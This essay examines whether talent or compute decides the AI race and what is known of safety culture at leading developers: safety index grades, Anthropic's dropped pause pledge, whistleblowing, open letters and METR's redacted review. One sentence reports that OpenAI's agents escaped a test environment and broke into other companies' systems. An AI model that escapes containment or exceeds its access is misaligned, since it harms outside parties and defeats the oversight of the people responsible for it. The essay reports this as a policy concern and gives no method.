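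In that world, the developer with the most chips would have a large advantage, because chips would run both the AI researchers and their experiments. Exceptional people would still matter if they were better than the models at picking problems. A small team could test a good idea far sooner than before, but so could anyone else who heard about it.

The other possibility is that a developer keeps its best model for its own researchers and gains a lead that money cannot match. If efficiency keeps doubling every three months,

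advantage in efficiency = 2^(months ahead ÷ 3)

A private model three months ahead of a rival's would make experiments twice as efficient, and one six months ahead, four times as efficient. OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. On this trend, a lead of less than two months would offset that gap. At the old rate of doubling every 14 months, the lead would have to be about eight months. The formula extrapolates from small experiments on one chip to whole companies, so it shows little more than how sensitive the race could become to a short lead.

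A private lead could also reinforce itself, because the better model helps build the next one. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated when such progress could sustain itself without more compute. With research fully automated, it could do so under most of the assumptions they considered. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress could sustain itself under far fewer assumptions, and under none once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. OpenAI says people still do an important part of the work.

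For now, the first outcome seems closer to what is happening. Developers sell models that are good enough to do research, and competitors have kept overtaking one another. Google's quick recovery in the fall of 2026 would be surprising if faster research had already put Anthropic out of its rivals' reach. But rankings of released models would not show a lead that a developer chose to hide.

The delay between a developer's first internal use of a model and its public release is worth tracking where companies disclose it, because public scores will become a worse guide to who is ahead if the delay grows. Outsiders could still notice a lead once its results reached the market. In simulations, Epoch AI's method reliably detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but it needs scores from new models.

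## What is known about safety culture at leading AI developers

When a developer keeps its best model secret, outsiders can't see how carefully it tests and uses that model. They therefore have to judge a leading developer's safety culture partly by reasoning about what kind of company is likely to lead, and two plausible arguments support opposite conclusions.

### Why the type of race might matter for safety

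If talent decides the race, a few researchers have skills that every company needs. Those who care about safety can choose an employer that shares their concern and make careful testing a condition of staying. A reckless company would lose its best people and fall behind, so the leading companies should be safer than the rest.

If resources decide the race, the leader is the company that raises the most money, and it has to satisfy investors who want growth and customers who want the best model as soon as possible. A company that spends two extra months on safety tests gives competitors two months to win its customers. Researchers who object would have little leverage because the company could hire others, so it would probably choose speed over safety whenever the two conflict.

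The first argument assumes that top researchers care more about safety than executives and investors do, that they would leave over it, and that their leaving would hurt the company. The second assumes that investors and customers won't pay for safety. That is not always true, since de Havilland lost years of sales to the Comet airliner's accidents. But investors bear only part of the harm when a disaster also hurts people who never used the product.

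Researchers have less leverage over a company's schedule when delays cost the company more. Suppose delaying a release for a safety test would cost $500 million in lost sales, and replacing a top researcher would cost $50 million. The company would lose less money by running the test if more than ten such researchers would otherwise quit. If its revenue grows tenfold, the same delay costs $5 billion, and more than a hundred researchers would have to threaten to quit, unless they had also become harder to replace. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew more than sixfold between the end of 2025 and July 2026, so its researchers' power over its schedule may have fallen.

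Both arguments also omit the size of the lead, even though in most models of races a larger lead lets the leader take more safety precautions, whether the lead came from talent or money.

### What outsiders can observe

Outsiders can read a company's published commitments, check whether it lets independent testers examine its models, and notice when employees complain or leave. The share of staff and computing power that a company devotes to safety would be more revealing, because it is hard to fake. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical employees worked mainly on safety. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number ("10+"). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but didn't say how large they were.

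Outside testing can also come too late to prevent some risks. OpenAI told the institute that external testers had finished only after many of its own teams had started using the model. Developers now rely on their models for research, so a dangerous model could do harm inside the company before any customer sees it. The institute also found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests, partly because some developers offer to pay the testers.

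A lack of complaints may mean that employees are satisfied or that they can't speak. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it and told them they could lose their shares if they refused. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critic's post, accuses Anthropic of putting concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and dropping them only after OpenAI's practice became public. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies in the index that have published their whistleblowing policies. Meta's written policy is reasonable, but the institute's reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticizing it.

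### Whether researchers would leave over safety

Many AI researchers are worried about AI. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something as bad. But researchers are not obviously more worried than other people. The Pew Research Center found that 51% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of AI experts. Neither study compared researchers with the executives and investors they would have to bargain with.

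Some researchers have left over safety. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling future superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and soon joined Anthropic. OpenAI disbanded their team, which it had promised a fifth of its computing power. *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reports that in June 2024, 13 people, mostly from OpenAI, signed an open letter accusing AI companies of retaliating against employees who raised safety concerns.

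These departures did not visibly slow OpenAI, which regained the lead on Epoch AI's capability index that September. The people most willing to leave over safety are often safety researchers, and a company can finish its next product without them. Their departure may also make the company less careful, since those who stay are likely to be less worried about safety.

OpenAI's employees had shown much greater power six months earlier, in November 2023, after the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board's duty was to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board had not accused him of a specific safety failure, and many employees expected to profit from a coming sale of shares. Scarce talent could clearly force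 a company to change course, but in this case it weakened the board that was meant to restrain the company.

Moves between companies are also hard to interpret. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Concern about safety could explain this, but so could Anthropic's rising value and its popularity with programmers. The researchers Meta hired in mid-2025, most of them from OpenAI, chose a company with a weaker safety record. In the institute's index that winter, Meta got a D and OpenAI a C+.

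More recent evidence comes from "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of AI companies published on July 28, 2026. The signers ask the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter had 1,134 signers on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*). By early August it had 1,324, including Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

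The letter is good evidence that some senior people at rival companies are concerned. It is weak evidence of whether they would leave, because signing carried almost no risk. Some signers run the companies, and OpenAI publicly supported the letter's aim in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signers were also a minority, since Google alone has thousands of employees working on AI.

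TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes an earlier letter in which nearly 1,000 employees of the two companies urged their employers to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on its use of AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept terms that Anthropic had refused.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into at least two other companies' systems. Altman said the accident forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

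### Safety grades and capability rankings

Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, using evidence collected up to June 3. They considered 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The overall score is the average of the six areas, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. The last column shows where each company stood on Artificial Analysis's capability index in mid-November.

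| Company | Safety score | Grade | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | First |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Second |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Third |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Lower |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | Lower |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | Lower |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | Lower |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | Lower |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Lower |

The three most capable developers had the three best safety scores. If safety and capability were unrelated, there would be a 1 in 84 chance of this happening. However, the match depends on the date. In early September, Meta had a better model than Google, so Meta would have been among the top three despite its D+ for safety.

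Nine companies are enough to suggest that leaders get better grades, but not to show why. Safety scores also rise with resources. Among the five American developers with estimates of computing power, the order at the end of 2025 was OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. A common measure of how well two rankings agree is

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

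Anthropic ranks two places higher for safety than for compute, OpenAI and Google each rank one place lower, and the other two companies rank the same on both. The rank correlation between safety and compute is 0.7, and random rankings of five companies would agree at least that well about 12% of the time. Five companies are too few to separate the influence of talented staff from that of money.

Leading companies might get better safety grades without having better safety habits, because they can afford to hire people to write safety policies and because new laws in California, New York and the European Union push them to publish more. The Future of Life Institute, which gives the grades, relies mainly on what companies disclose. It acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish secrecy from bad practice and may undervalue safety culture. Chinese companies may also look worse because their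 government expects them to follow its rules instead of making public promises.

Even so, the leading companies were not the most careless by these grades, which contradicts a simple version of the argument that speed always wins. DeepSeek and Mistral had smaller budgets and were no more careful. But the leaders were not safe in absolute terms. Anthropic and OpenAI had the best grade for plans to control extremely powerful AI, a D+.

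### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's founders made safety the company's main purpose. Anthropic now leads the race and needs huge amounts of outside money, so its conduct will probably show whether a company founded for safety can stay careful under commercial pressure.

Anthropic has given up some money for its principles. In February 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and lost its contract. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk". The institute's reviewers still criticized Anthropic's military work, citing a reported link between its technology and a strike on a school in Iran.

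In the same week, Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. The company had originally committed to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not put those safeguards in place in time (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). On February 24, Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of the policy without that commitment.

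Anthropic argues that some promises make sense only if competitors match them, because a careful company that stops alone will fall behind less careful ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company turned some requirements, including a demanding standard for protecting models from theft, into recommendations for the whole industry, but did not lower any existing safeguard. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity says that the policy had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

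Gan's model partly supports Anthropic's argument, since one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. But a promise that lapses when competitors speed up provides no protection when people would most need it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up development, and faster development gives every company a reason to weaken its commitments further. The Future of Life Institute reports that by June, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders considered Anthropic's change a broken promise, and that some stopped trusting any AI company's commitments.

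Criticism grew as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. On November 18, the day before trading was to begin, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the center's three charges: that Anthropic warns self-improving AI systems could escape human control yet presents its work on them to investors as an advantage, that it weakened its scaling policy, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

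The signers include the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and people who want AI development to go faster. A co-founder of xAI also signed, so some signers may have commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic. The charges matter more than the number of signers, and the change to the scaling policy is public record. The statement does not contradict Anthropic's first place in the AI Safety Index, because the most careful of nine companies can still be unsafe. Favoritism is unlikely to explain Anthropic's grade, since the Future of Life Institute's chair and president both signed the statement, as did David Krueger, one of the index's reviewers.

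Amodei has responded to competitive pressure by asking for rules that bind everyone. In September he called for the industry to slow down, though he opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

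Based on the trend in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, a company that waited 90 days while its competitors did not would give up a twofold advantage in research efficiency. Amodei's preference for a law is therefore consistent with both sincere concern and a wish to slow down competitors.

Anthropic had promoted less ambitious legislation before November. A draft bill it had circulated in Congress leaked in October, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already under consideration. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, replied that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted and that Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026) was unconvinced, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is normally asking for what the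 bill contains.

### How the other American leaders compare

OpenAI also began with a mission to develop AI safely. The institute's reviewers gave it the highest marks for risk assessment, praising its broad tests and its work with outside evaluators. But its leaders can overrule its internal safety advisory group, and its safety framework lets the company relax requirements if competitors behave less carefully. The reviewers also found that its treatment of whistleblowers fell short of its published policy.

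Google was cautious about releasing a chatbot until ChatGPT threatened its business, which suggests that wealth encourages caution only while a company feels secure. The reviewers could not tell who at Google DeepMind could stop a release that top executives wanted. They also cited complaints of retaliation and employees' objections to military contracts.

Meta's grade rose from D to D+ after it published a more detailed safety framework, and the reviewers noticed that it took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after its leadership changed. The researchers it hired from OpenAI and other competitors may have brought better habits. The new framework, which gives Meta's board no power over model releases, could also be a response to approaching legal deadlines.

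xAI had much more computing power than most of the world's developers, but the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Its published framework includes thresholds for dangerous capabilities but no procedure that would stop a release if a model crossed one. It also received an F for current harms after reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of real people, including minors. It was the only one of these five companies that did not answer the institute's survey. Elon Musk controls the company and has warned about AI risks for years, so a leader's stated concern is no guarantee of careful practice.

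### Why valuable know-how discourages openness

Anthropic gave METR unusually good access for its study of how much AI was speeding up research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time evaluators worked at the company. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free.

This access led to public criticism of Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly designed survey of employees. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning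 threshold.

The public and private versions of that risk report also differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public wording was defensible, but it left out uncertainty that would have worried readers more.

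Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the key evidence to avoid speeding up competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

This complicates the argument that talent makes leaders safer. Competitors can copy some methods by reading about them, so a company that leads because of its methods has a strong reason to keep outsiders from seeing how it works. A company that leads because it owns more chips has less to hide, since nobody can copy a data center from a description. Anthropic's reason for secrecy may be sincere, because sharing its methods could speed up the whole race, but outsiders can't check whether a particular redaction protected the public or only the company's lead. That reason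 also doesn't explain why Anthropic didn't tell the Future of Life Institute how many people work on safety, since the number would be of little use to a competitor.
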